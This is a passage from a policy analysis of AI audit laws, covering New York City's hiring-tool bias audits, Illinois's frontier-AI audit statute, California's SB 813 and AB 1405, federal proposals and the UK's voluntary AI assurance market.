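|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These numbers don't prove that any employer broke the law, even though they look like widespread noncompliance. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, or might use one but give its score too little weight for the law to apply. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have hidden a bad result, or posted the audit where the students didn't find it. A missing notice is also weak evidence, because employers may send notices by email or post and the students did not submit applications. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't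 tell how many of the others were required to.

The researchers also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city. This suggests the law changed that employer's behaviour, though it is unclear whether applicants benefited.

The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. But Gerchick and colleagues searched more widely and also found few audits. After more than a year, they had found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Only 13 of the 25 reports they had found for 2023 were followed by another in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year for tools still in use.

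In the first study, only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, a suspiciously good result. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two findings are more consistent than they look, because a full audit contains 23 ratios. If each ratio had an independent nine in 386 chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of full audits would include at least one. One low ratio in an audit is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it seems, especially if it concerns a small group.

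### What auditors said in interviews

Interviews suggest that employers do hide bad results. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). Several audit providers said clients had paid for an audit of a tool within the law's scope and then decided not to publish it, as Wright and colleagues report. Auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below the four-fifths mark.

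An employer has an obvious reason to withhold an unfavorable audit. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, while not publishing risks a modest fine, and the agency may never notice the violation. Wright and colleagues found one report that fits this pattern. It had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and the employer had removed it from its website before the study began. The employer did not reply to their questions, and it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

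The auditors interviewed also had serious trouble getting data, because the employer hires the auditor but the vendor often holds the records. Some worried that the law's vague wording would let less scrupulous competitors choose whichever data gave the best result. Auditors sell this work and would gain from stricter rules, and 16 interviews can't show how often any of this happens. But the auditors also described audits that were never published, a practice outsiders could hardly have discovered any other way.

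### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a report published on 2 December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP received two complaints about hiring tools in those two years, Hoodline (2026) reports. This is not surprising, because DCWP asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which applicants rarely know if the employer has published nothing. Complaints were also misdirected. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, says that only three of the auditors' 12 test calls reached the right place.

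DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Some of these may not have been actual violations, and one company could account for several, so the count does not show how many companies broke the law. Even so, the gap suggests that DCWP's reviewers were missing problems that other officials could see. If the agency could not recognise violations, receiving more complaints would not have helped much.

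Gerchick and colleagues, writing in 2025, knew of no enforcement action under the law.

### The city's response and changes in 2026

DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts these bias audits, so it has a commercial interest in telling employers to expect stricter enforcement.

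The city has since given DCWP more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), in which the law firm also advises employers to list their automated hiring tools. The agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The agency will have to divide its attention between hiring tools and its other priorities, which include personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

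The New York City Council has not yet fixed the audit law itself, but its *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how algorithmic tools affect employees. A bill from May 2026 would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement to other agencies. The office might help with misdirected calls, but applicants would still have to know that a tool had assessed them before they could complain.

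Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited its discriminatory use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). New York City's audit law, by contrast, requires only the measurement of bias and leaves the prohibition of discrimination to other laws, which a different city agency enforces.

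### What a better statute could repair

The narrow definition would be the easiest fault to fix. The Council left the meaning of "substantially assist" to DCWP, which revised its draft rules after employers, vendors and campaigners commented. In January 2023 the New York Civil Liberties Union warned that the proposed rules "would stymie the law's mandate" (NYCLU, 2023). Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Applicants assessed by the same software would then have the same protection. This would also cover some trivial tools, but lawmakers could exempt the smallest employers.

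Under a wider definition, employers could still decide privately that the law does not apply to them. A statute could prevent this by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a yearly statement of the hiring software it uses, even if it uses none. Failing to file would then be a clear violation. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the agency before they use a tool, and the agency to keep all audits on a public website. This would also stop employers from replacing old reports with new ones at the same web address, which the researchers saw happen.

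Employers would still have a reason to hide bad results. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio, though they admit that any such number would be arbitrary. With a minimum of 0.8, an employer that published a ratio of 0.6 would have to fix the tool or stop using it. But auditors would be under more pressure to find data that gave 0.81, and the minimum would be unfair to employers with small groups of applicants unless it allowed for chance. A requirement to send every result to the regulator, with a penalty large enough to outweigh the risk of a lawsuit, seems a better first step.

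Changing the law would only partly fix its enforcement. Wright and colleagues say the law gives DCWP no power to start its own investigations or demand documents. But DCWP reviewed 32 companies, and WilmerHale says the agency's commissioner can issue subpoenas, so the agency may have partly chosen to rely on complaints. Lawmakers could require DCWP to check a random sample of employers each year, and could allow applicants to sue over missing audits. They would also have to fund staff who can tell a sound audit from a bad one.

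The metric is the hardest part to repair. A law could easily require separate results for each employer, ratios at the cut-off the employer uses, and a range that allows for missing data. Adding age would be feasible where employers can collect dates of birth separately from applications. Disability would be much harder to add, because many applicants won't disclose it and because a tool that works for a deaf applicant may fail a blind one, so a single ratio would mean little. Testing validity requires evidence of how people perform in the job, and an employer never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have done.

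## Audit laws for frontier AI in Illinois, California and other US states

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. New York City already required AI audits, but only for hiring tools. The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a related California bill.

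### Whom the Illinois law covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates' revenue counts, the law covers a small laboratory that belongs to a large technology company. But a start-up that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing would not have to be audited, however capable its model was.

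The Act is about catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done so in one of these ways:

- It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
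- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

A model that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would fall outside this definition.

The auditor checks the duties in one section of the Act, which requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The rules on whistleblowers and on reporting safety incidents are in other sections, so the mandatory audit does not cover them. Leaving out incident reporting is strange, because its 72-hour deadline would be among the easiest duties to audit.

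The ban on misleading statements could make the audit go beyond checking whether a developer followed its framework, which wouldn't require the auditor to ask whether a model was dangerous. If the developer has told the public that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, an auditor looking for misleading statements has to examine the evidence for that claim. However, the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor might ask only whether the developer had decent evidence, not whether the claim was true.

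### How the audit works

From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year. A company that crosses the threshold later gets 90 days to comply.

| Part of the audit | What Illinois requires | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety | Who decides whether an auditor is competent |
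| Independence | No financial interest between auditor and developer in either direction; no pay that depends on the result | Job offers, and whether consulting work is a financial interest |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | Whether "materials" include the models themselves, and whether staff must answer questions |
| Security | The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may insist on review at its offices | How the auditor then documents the evidence |
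| Timing | Publication within 30 days after the developer receives the report | When the auditor must finish, and what period the audit covers |

The competence rule lets an accounting firm qualify by hiring specialists for the job, which is probably realistic because few people have both skills.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The assessment of controls must cover whether the senior staff in charge of safety have real authority. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, list everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it, much as in financial auditing.

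The developer publishes a redacted version of the report and a summary of the findings on its website. Because it writes the summary itself, it can present the findings favorably, but it is not allowed to make materially misleading statements about its compliance with its framework.

The first audits in Illinois could cover little. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, so an auditor who started in January 2028 would have no record of compliance with the framework rule to examine. The first reports could come out late in 2028 or well into 2029.

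The Illinois law should be easier to enforce than New York City's, under which outsiders can't tell which employers need an audit. From 2027, large frontier developers must file a yearly disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed, so anyone can check which of them have not published an audit. A developer could stay off the list by not filing, but there are so few frontier developers that people would probably notice, and the state can fine it $1,000 a day.

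### Where the Illinois audit is weak

The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". "Generally accepted auditing standards" is the accounting term for the rules on auditing a company's accounts. Those rules require an auditor to plan the work, gather enough suitable evidence and document it, which would also be useful at an AI developer, but they don't help an auditor decide how many attempts to break a safeguard are enough, or whether a test of biological knowledge measures anything relevant to weapons. Accountants' separate attestation standards, which cover subjects other than accounts, would fit better, but they too rely on someone else to supply suitable criteria.

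The security limits that the Act permits could also conflict with these standards. An auditor who is not allowed to take notes or keep copies will struggle to document the evidence, and might be unable to defend the report a year later. The developer and the auditor could solve this by storing the auditor's working papers in a locked room at the developer's offices, but the Act does not require them to.

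"Substantially complied" is also hard to apply, and the Act does not define "substantially" or "material". Suppose a developer's framework promises 50 tests before each release, and the developer runs 49. It has run 98% of them, but most people would call the lapse serious if it skipped the test for help with biological weapons. An accountant would normally ask what a reasonable investor would want to know, but this law is meant to protect the public. An auditor could reasonably ask instead what would matter to someone the model might harm, and would then treat many more lapses as material.

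Some leeway is sensible, because readers learn very little from all-or-nothing opinions like those in the EU's Digital Services Act audits. But Illinois also doesn't specify whether the auditor should give reasonable or limited assurance, so readers will have to study the description of methods to find out how much work the auditor did to reach a conclusion.

The most serious weakness may be that the state is entitled only to a redacted report, even if officials ask for access. The developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, but nobody outside the company has to approve the redactions. If an auditor found that a developer's monitoring of its internal agents had been off for a week, the developer might redact the passage on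 cybersecurity grounds, and the state would learn only that a passage about monitoring was missing.

The Act exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit. But the Attorney General would normally need a reason to suspect a violation before suing, and the evidence might be in a redacted passage. Hackers could break into government computers, which is a good argument for keeping the most sensitive details off them. However, the Act already requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and limits access to staff who need to see them. Lawmakers could have treated full audit reports the same way.

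The penalties are small for companies of this size, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to get an audit, failing to publish the report and breaking the framework are all violations. Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act, although people harmed by a model keep whatever rights they have under other laws. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, a thorough audit could cost $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first one might lose no money. The bad publicity would probably be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

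### Disclosure without audits in California and New York

Illinois took most of its law from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template shared by all three laws, which use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The comparison below follows Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

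| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Registration with the state | Every year | None | Every two years |
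| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Developers in California and New York must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins calls this a self-described policy commitment. A developer that invited an outside group to test one model for a week could comply by describing that test.

The laws in Illinois, California and New York overlap so much that a developer will probably write one framework for all three states. If an Illinois auditor finds that the developer broke that framework, the finding will also matter in California and New York, where officials can read the published report. Illinois audits may therefore provide evidence to states that don't require audits.

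Both earlier laws could have included audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates pushed for such a requirement and that it did not survive in either of them. California legislators have proposed AI audits repeatedly, as these bills show:

| California bill | Audits it would have required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of the largest models, every year | Governor vetoed the bill |
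| SB 53 (2025) | Large developers' compliance with their own safety protocols, every year | Became law without the audit |
| SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots, regularly | Became law without the audit |
| AB 1064 (2025) | Chatbots available to children, regularly | Governor vetoed the bill |
| SB 503 (2025) | Health-care AI that might be biased | Lost the audit; still pending in July 2026 |
| AB 1018 (2025) | Systems used in consequential decisions about people | Still pending in July 2026 |

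An earlier version of SB 53 had an audit clause similar to the one Illinois later adopted. The auditor would have had access to any material reasonably necessary, and the results would have gone to California's Attorney General.

In a letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups described the supply of AI auditors as "virtually non-existent" and complained that auditors had no standard procedures or rules of professional conduct. Drawing on the letter, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards, rather than a lack of interest in audits.

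The Chamber's argument that audits lack standards is only partly convincing. It also opposed SB 813 unless amended, at a stage when the bill would have created a state commission to write those standards. That objection was reasonable in itself, because seven commissioners could not have the expertise to set standards for AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. But because the Chamber opposed the commission as well as the audits, it may have other reasons for disliking audits, such as their cost.

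### The case for licensed private regulators

California's answer to the lack of a framework began as a much more ambitious proposal for "regulatory markets" in AI, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have argued for since 2019. The government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Every AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The government would supervise the private regulators and withdraw the licence of any whose clients missed the target.

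Hadfield and Clark argue for private regulators first because governments are short of expertise, which is also an argument for auditors. They add that legislators write rules slowly, whereas private regulators could change their methods whenever the technology changed. Competition would push these regulators to look for cheaper and better tests, since one that could prove safety in a week would win clients from one that needed three months. A group of academics and civil society experts made a similar argument for SB 813 in 2025, saying that nobody could forecast what AI would be able to do or when.

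But a private regulator, like an auditor, could also win clients by being lenient. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis of the bill's first version, warned that this could lead to a "race to the bottom". Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would withdraw a lenient regulator's licence.

That answer works if the government can observe the outcomes. For example, a state could count crashes per million miles and soon find out which regulator was approving dangerous self-driving cars. The answer works poorly for catastrophes. Suppose two regulators have five clients each. The lax regulator's clients each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the strict regulator's clients each have a 0.1% chance. After five years, there is a 78% chance (0.99^25) that the lax regulator's clients have caused no catastrophe, compared with 98%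 for the strict one, so the two records would usually look identical. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes expertise that the proposal assumes it lacks. The proposal still reduces the problem, because examining a handful of regulators takes fewer experts than examining every model.

There might also be very few private certifiers. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify. Fathom may have been right, but it hoped to benefit from the law it was proposing. With two or three certifiers, companies would have little choice, and the state might hesitate to shut down a bad one.

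### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

The first version of SB 813 offered companies protection from lawsuits if they chose to buy certification, whereas a regulatory market would require them to buy it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records how this protection shrank as legislators amended the bill.

| Version | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
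| After the April 2025 hearing | The court presumes that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, until someone shows evidence to the contrary |
| June 2026 | No protection; failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability |
| Final law, September 2026 | The fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee illustrated the danger of the first version with a hypothetical fleet of self-driving cars. A company buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems and uses the cars anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the software's developer, because neither meant to kill anyone. The committee added that companies would have had a reason not to look for dangers in certified products, since knowing about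 a danger might help prove intent.

The change to a presumption removed most of the developer's protection from liability. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person already has to prove that the developer was careless, so a presumption of care that contrary evidence can rebut adds fairly little to that burden.

The final law kept hardly any of the original bill's protection for developers. A developer can tell a jury that it was audited, and the jury can decide how much weight to give that. Consumer lawyers who opposed the original bill argued that courts could already consider compliance with good safety standards, so the clause may change nothing. Because the clause requires only that an audit took place, not that the result was good, an injured person might also use it, for example to show that an auditor had warned the developer.

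### What California's verification organisations will do

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a process for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO is an auditor the agency recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems or models.

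The agency must publish the criteria for becoming an IVO, drawing on existing standards where it can. The criteria must cover an applicant's technical staff, its methods for assessing risk, its conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept the market rate from those companies, but its pay must not depend on the result. It must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an IVO, for example after a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

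No company has to hire an IVO. With the liability shield gone, the main reason to hire one is to win customers' trust, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee thought might be enough of an incentive. It could be enough for a company that sells to hospitals or government departments, but a developer with a dangerous model and plenty of demand has much less reason to pay for an assessment.

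The final law also dropped the commission that would have written safety standards. The June 2026 version had planned two levels, a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced one for systems that went well beyond it. The final law mostly provides a way to judge assessors and doesn't specify what level of risk they should accept. Dropping the commission also makes the clause on lawsuits hard to interpret, because the clause applies to audits done under "a standard identified under this chapter", and the agency no longer has to issue any standard for AI systems. The working groups that advise the agency could recommend some. These groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will have a say in who is fit to assess it.

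Virginia took up the same idea a few months before California. On 8 April 2026, its governor approved HB 797, which concerns a framework for independent verification organisations, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

### California's register of auditors

AB 1405 deals with auditors' conduct. It requires California to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law.

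The 2025 version of this definition, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, covered only audits that a state statute required, and California required none. The final definition seems to include voluntary work, such as a review of whether a developer follows the framework that SB 53 obliges it to follow. It probably does not include testing a model's capabilities or trying to break its safeguards, unless the testers are also checking the company's legal compliance. Much of METR's and Apollo Research's work could therefore remain outside the register.

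Registering will be fairly easy. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires an auditor to list its certifications, the laws under which it conducts audits and the standards it applies, and to explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The auditor does not have to pass an examination or hold a licence, and the register will carry a notice that the state does not endorse anyone on it. The members of an audit team must, however, have the necessary skills between them. The agency can investigate complaints, remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the Attorney General. Members of the public will be able to report misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees who do so.

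Unlike Illinois law, AB 1405 requires the audit report to describe what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. This should help readers avoid mistaking a narrow audit for a broad one. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

The legislature weakened the rules on people moving between auditors and the companies they audit. An earlier draft barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are working on the audit, so they could accept one the day after it ends. The legislature also kept a narrower version of a second ban, under which an auditor may not assign someone to an audit if the company employed that person in the previous 12 months in a role with material responsibility for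 the subject of the audit. An engineer who left OpenAI's safety team in March could not audit that team's work in September, but someone who left its sales department could. The ban on joining a company after auditing it would probably have been more useful, since it addressed auditors' hopes of a future job there.

Licensed accountants still have to register, but they can satisfy the rules on independence and report contents by following their own profession's standards. If one of them breaks the law, the state's accountancy board investigates. Accountants have long experience with such standards and can lose their licences, which makes the exemption easier to defend. But it does nothing to ensure that they understand AI, and a small non-profit evaluator will have to learn a new set of rules that a large accounting firm can mostly ignore.

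Illinois will need its first auditors a year before California's register has to open. Neither a listing on the register nor IVO status counts towards the Illinois competence requirement, but a developer could still use both as evidence that it chose its auditor carefully.

### Federal plans and the threat of pre-emption

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. The six companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September are due to hire external auditors by 31 December, a year before Illinois requires any. The early start could give developers and auditors practice, but the accord imposes no penalty on a company that withdraws.

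A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would go further than Illinois. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it for discussion in June 2026. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verification organisations, and each large frontier developer would have to hire one twice a year. The verifier would assess whether the developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer complied with the Act, and would have access to staff and unredacted documents. The Center would receive the results and could refer problems to the US Attorney General or revoke a verifier's licence.

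These terms would fix several of the Illinois law's faults, especially that no one judges whether a framework is good enough. They are also closer to a regulatory market than anything California enacted, since developers would have to buy the service from licensed private firms, so the draft would face the same objection about lenient verifiers. Having the Center review individual results would help if it could hire people able to spot a poor audit.

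Anthropic has proposed its own federal rules. In a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block the release of any that fail safety tests. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would give an independent evaluator access to a developer's most capable models and to an unredacted risk report. The evaluator would publish a review covering whether the developer's redactions were appropriate and whether the evaluator disagreed with the developer's main claims, neither of which Illinois requires. Anthropic already commissions similar reviews, so such a rule would cost it less than some competitors. Anthropic would also lose the kind of veto it held over METR's August review, because evaluators would generally be free to publish anything that is not confidential.

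In preparation for a federal law, Illinois lets a developer satisfy the state's Act by complying with federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent. Those rules must include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer that chose this route and then broke the federal rules would also violate Illinois law. The White House accord is unlikely to qualify because it requires nothing of a company that declines to take part.

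Congress could also pre-empt (override) state laws without requiring audits itself, but it has not done so yet. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department, by executive order, to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but a successful lawsuit or a new federal law could end the Illinois audit requirement before audits begin in 2028.

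## The UK's voluntary assurance market compared with the state laws

The United Kingdom has no law like the one in Illinois. Its government wants companies to buy AI assurance by choice, because their customers ask for it, and is trying to make that market larger and better. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out the plan in its September 2025 roadmap. Ministers hoped that businesses would adopt AI faster if they had good reason to trust it, and that assurance would itself become a sizeable industry.

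### What the market figures count

According to the roadmap, 524 companies supply AI assurance in the UK. They added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and the government thinks this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. The first two figures come from DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), which used economic analysis by the consultancy Frontier Economics.

Of the 524 firms, 225 develop AI, 182 are diversified firms, 84 specialise in AI assurance and 33 are companies that adopt AI and do assurance in-house. Almost half therefore develop AI or use it themselves, though some of these may still do good assurance work. The total is not a count of independent auditors, because it includes firms that sell advice, training or testing software and leaves out universities and non-profit groups, which don't provide commercial services. The government acknowledges that third-party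 assurers make up a relatively small part of the market. It also gives a second count, of 161 UK-based assurance firms, without explaining how this relates to the 524.

The projections vary even more. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* estimates that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it keeps growing at roughly the rate of the previous five years. That implies growth of about 18.5% a year for 11 years (1.01 × 1.185^11 ≈ 6.53). Reaching £18.8 billion would require about 30% a year. The government made the higher figure conditional on the country overcoming the barriers to widespread AI adoption, but the roadmap contains no calculation to support it. Both figures were still in use in June 2026, when a director of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, spoke of sixfold growth and techUK's own statement gave a figure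 of nearly £19 billion.

Even current demand is hard to measure. DSIT estimated the gap between what suppliers earn and what customers might be willing to spend at £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion. The 84 specialised companies are better evidence of growth, since a 2023 government study found only 17, although the two studies may have searched differently.

### The four barriers

The roadmap names four barriers to a good third-party market: quality, skills, access to information and innovation.

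Quality is a problem because customers can't easily tell a good assurer from a bad one, and the technical standards that might help them are unfinished. The UK government cites research by the World Privacy Forum suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measurements that could cause harm. A company that buys such a tool could be worse off than if it had bought nothing, because it would believe it had dealt with the problem.

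DSIT worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to find out what skills AI auditors need. All auditors need to understand risks, regulation and the sector they work in, and to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Those who audit governance also need leadership and strategic skills, and those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. Assurance firms mostly train their own staff, because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use. Small firms especially struggle to attract and keep qualified people.

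Clients often withhold information from assurers to protect commercial secrets. Some give priority to releasing their product, or don't realise how risky it is. Others worry about handing over too much, since nobody has settled what an assurer needs for each kind of job. A client asked for training data, for example, cannot tell whether the request is normal.

The government uses "innovation" to mean new ways of testing AI, which have to keep up with the technology. Investors have little incentive to fund this work, and the UK has few places where developers and assurers can do it together. Singapore has tried to solve the second problem by pairing assurance providers with companies deploying generative AI.

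### Why the government started with people

The government considered three ways to raise quality:

| Route | What gets approval | Main attraction | Main difficulty in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | Individual assurers | Clients can see who has the right skills | Few suitable courses and qualifications |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Different firms do the same job in the same way | Experts still disagree about the best methods |
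| Accreditation | The assurance firm | Clients can find competent firms, including abroad | Firms offer very different services, and few standards exist |

It chose to start with people, mainly because it thought the market too immature for the other two. If a certifier approves a method before experts agree on it, customers may wrongly assume that they do, and the firm using it may hesitate to improve it in case it loses the certificate. Assurers also combine methods differently for each client, so a certificate for one method would cover only part of a job. Certification can also be slow. Approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have opted out because of the cost.

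Accrediting whole firms raises a different problem, because assurers do such varied work that it is hard to write one set of requirements that is useful for all of them. One might review a bank's policies, while another tries to make a chatbot misbehave.

People can adapt to new methods more easily than a certificate can be updated. The UK also had a recent model in its Cyber Security Council, which defines the skills security professionals need and recognises specialisms among them. The government still thought it was too early to create a regulated profession like law or dentistry. It planned to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills, and later move to certification (training people in a subject) or registration (checking the skills they already have). Auditors would probably come first, because auditing is more mature than other kinds of assurance.

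This order seems sensible for dealing with incompetence, but it does little about conflicts of interest. Gujarat's pollution auditors were certified too, but that did not make them honest. A code of ethics might require AI auditors to be independent, but their income would still depend on their clients.

The government's plan also left out certification of AI products. A hospital might eventually be able to check that an auditor is qualified, but it would still have to read the auditor's report to learn about the product.

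### What the government had delivered by late 2026

| Promise | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A consortium to build the profession | Launched in June 2026, for an initial year |
| Voluntary code of ethics | Due by mid-2027 |
| Skills and competencies framework | Due by mid-2027 |
| Map of the information assurers need | Due by mid-2027 |
| £11 million innovation fund | First round due in spring 2026; no awards listed by late July |

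BCS, the professional body for people who work in computing, leads the consortium. Its *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the other founding members, including the accreditation body UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society. Lara Groves of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who led the interviews with New York's bias auditors, called the consortium's support for practitioners "much-needed".

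The members have divided the work into five streams, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. Three cover skills, ethics and access to information. The ethics group is also supposed to design a way for practitioners to show that they follow the code, probably a professional register. The fourth stream covers data standards and making British qualifications usable abroad. The fifth covers longer-term questions, such as whether to certify or register people and whether to include staff who check their own employer's systems.

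techUK runs the consortium's industry advisory group, through which companies that build, buy and sell AI can comment on all of this. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the UK's standards of measurement, has a more technical role. It has opened a Centre for AI Measurement to work on making tests of AI consistent and scientifically sound. This may turn out to be the most useful part of the programme for auditors of frontier models, who lack agreed tests more than they lack a code of ethics.

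No AI developer or specialist AI evaluator is among the founding members. This protects the consortium from capture by the companies that its future professionals will audit, but people with little experience of testing frontier models may end up defining the skills for doing so. Some members also have their own interests. BSI, for example, sells AI certification and will help write the skills framework.

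Progress has been slow compared with the pace of AI development. The consortium started nine months after the roadmap was published, so its first products could arrive almost two years after the roadmap. In *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026), techUK describes delivery as "well underway" and points to the consortium's work and NPL's new centre, but does not mention a finished code or framework.

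The fund is harder to assess. The government said in 2025 that applications would open in spring 2026. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, still described the grants in the future tense when it was updated on 28 July. The fund is much bigger than the government's previous competition in this field, which gave just over £500,000 to four teams working on bias. But it is only 1% of the £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware that Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* reported in June.

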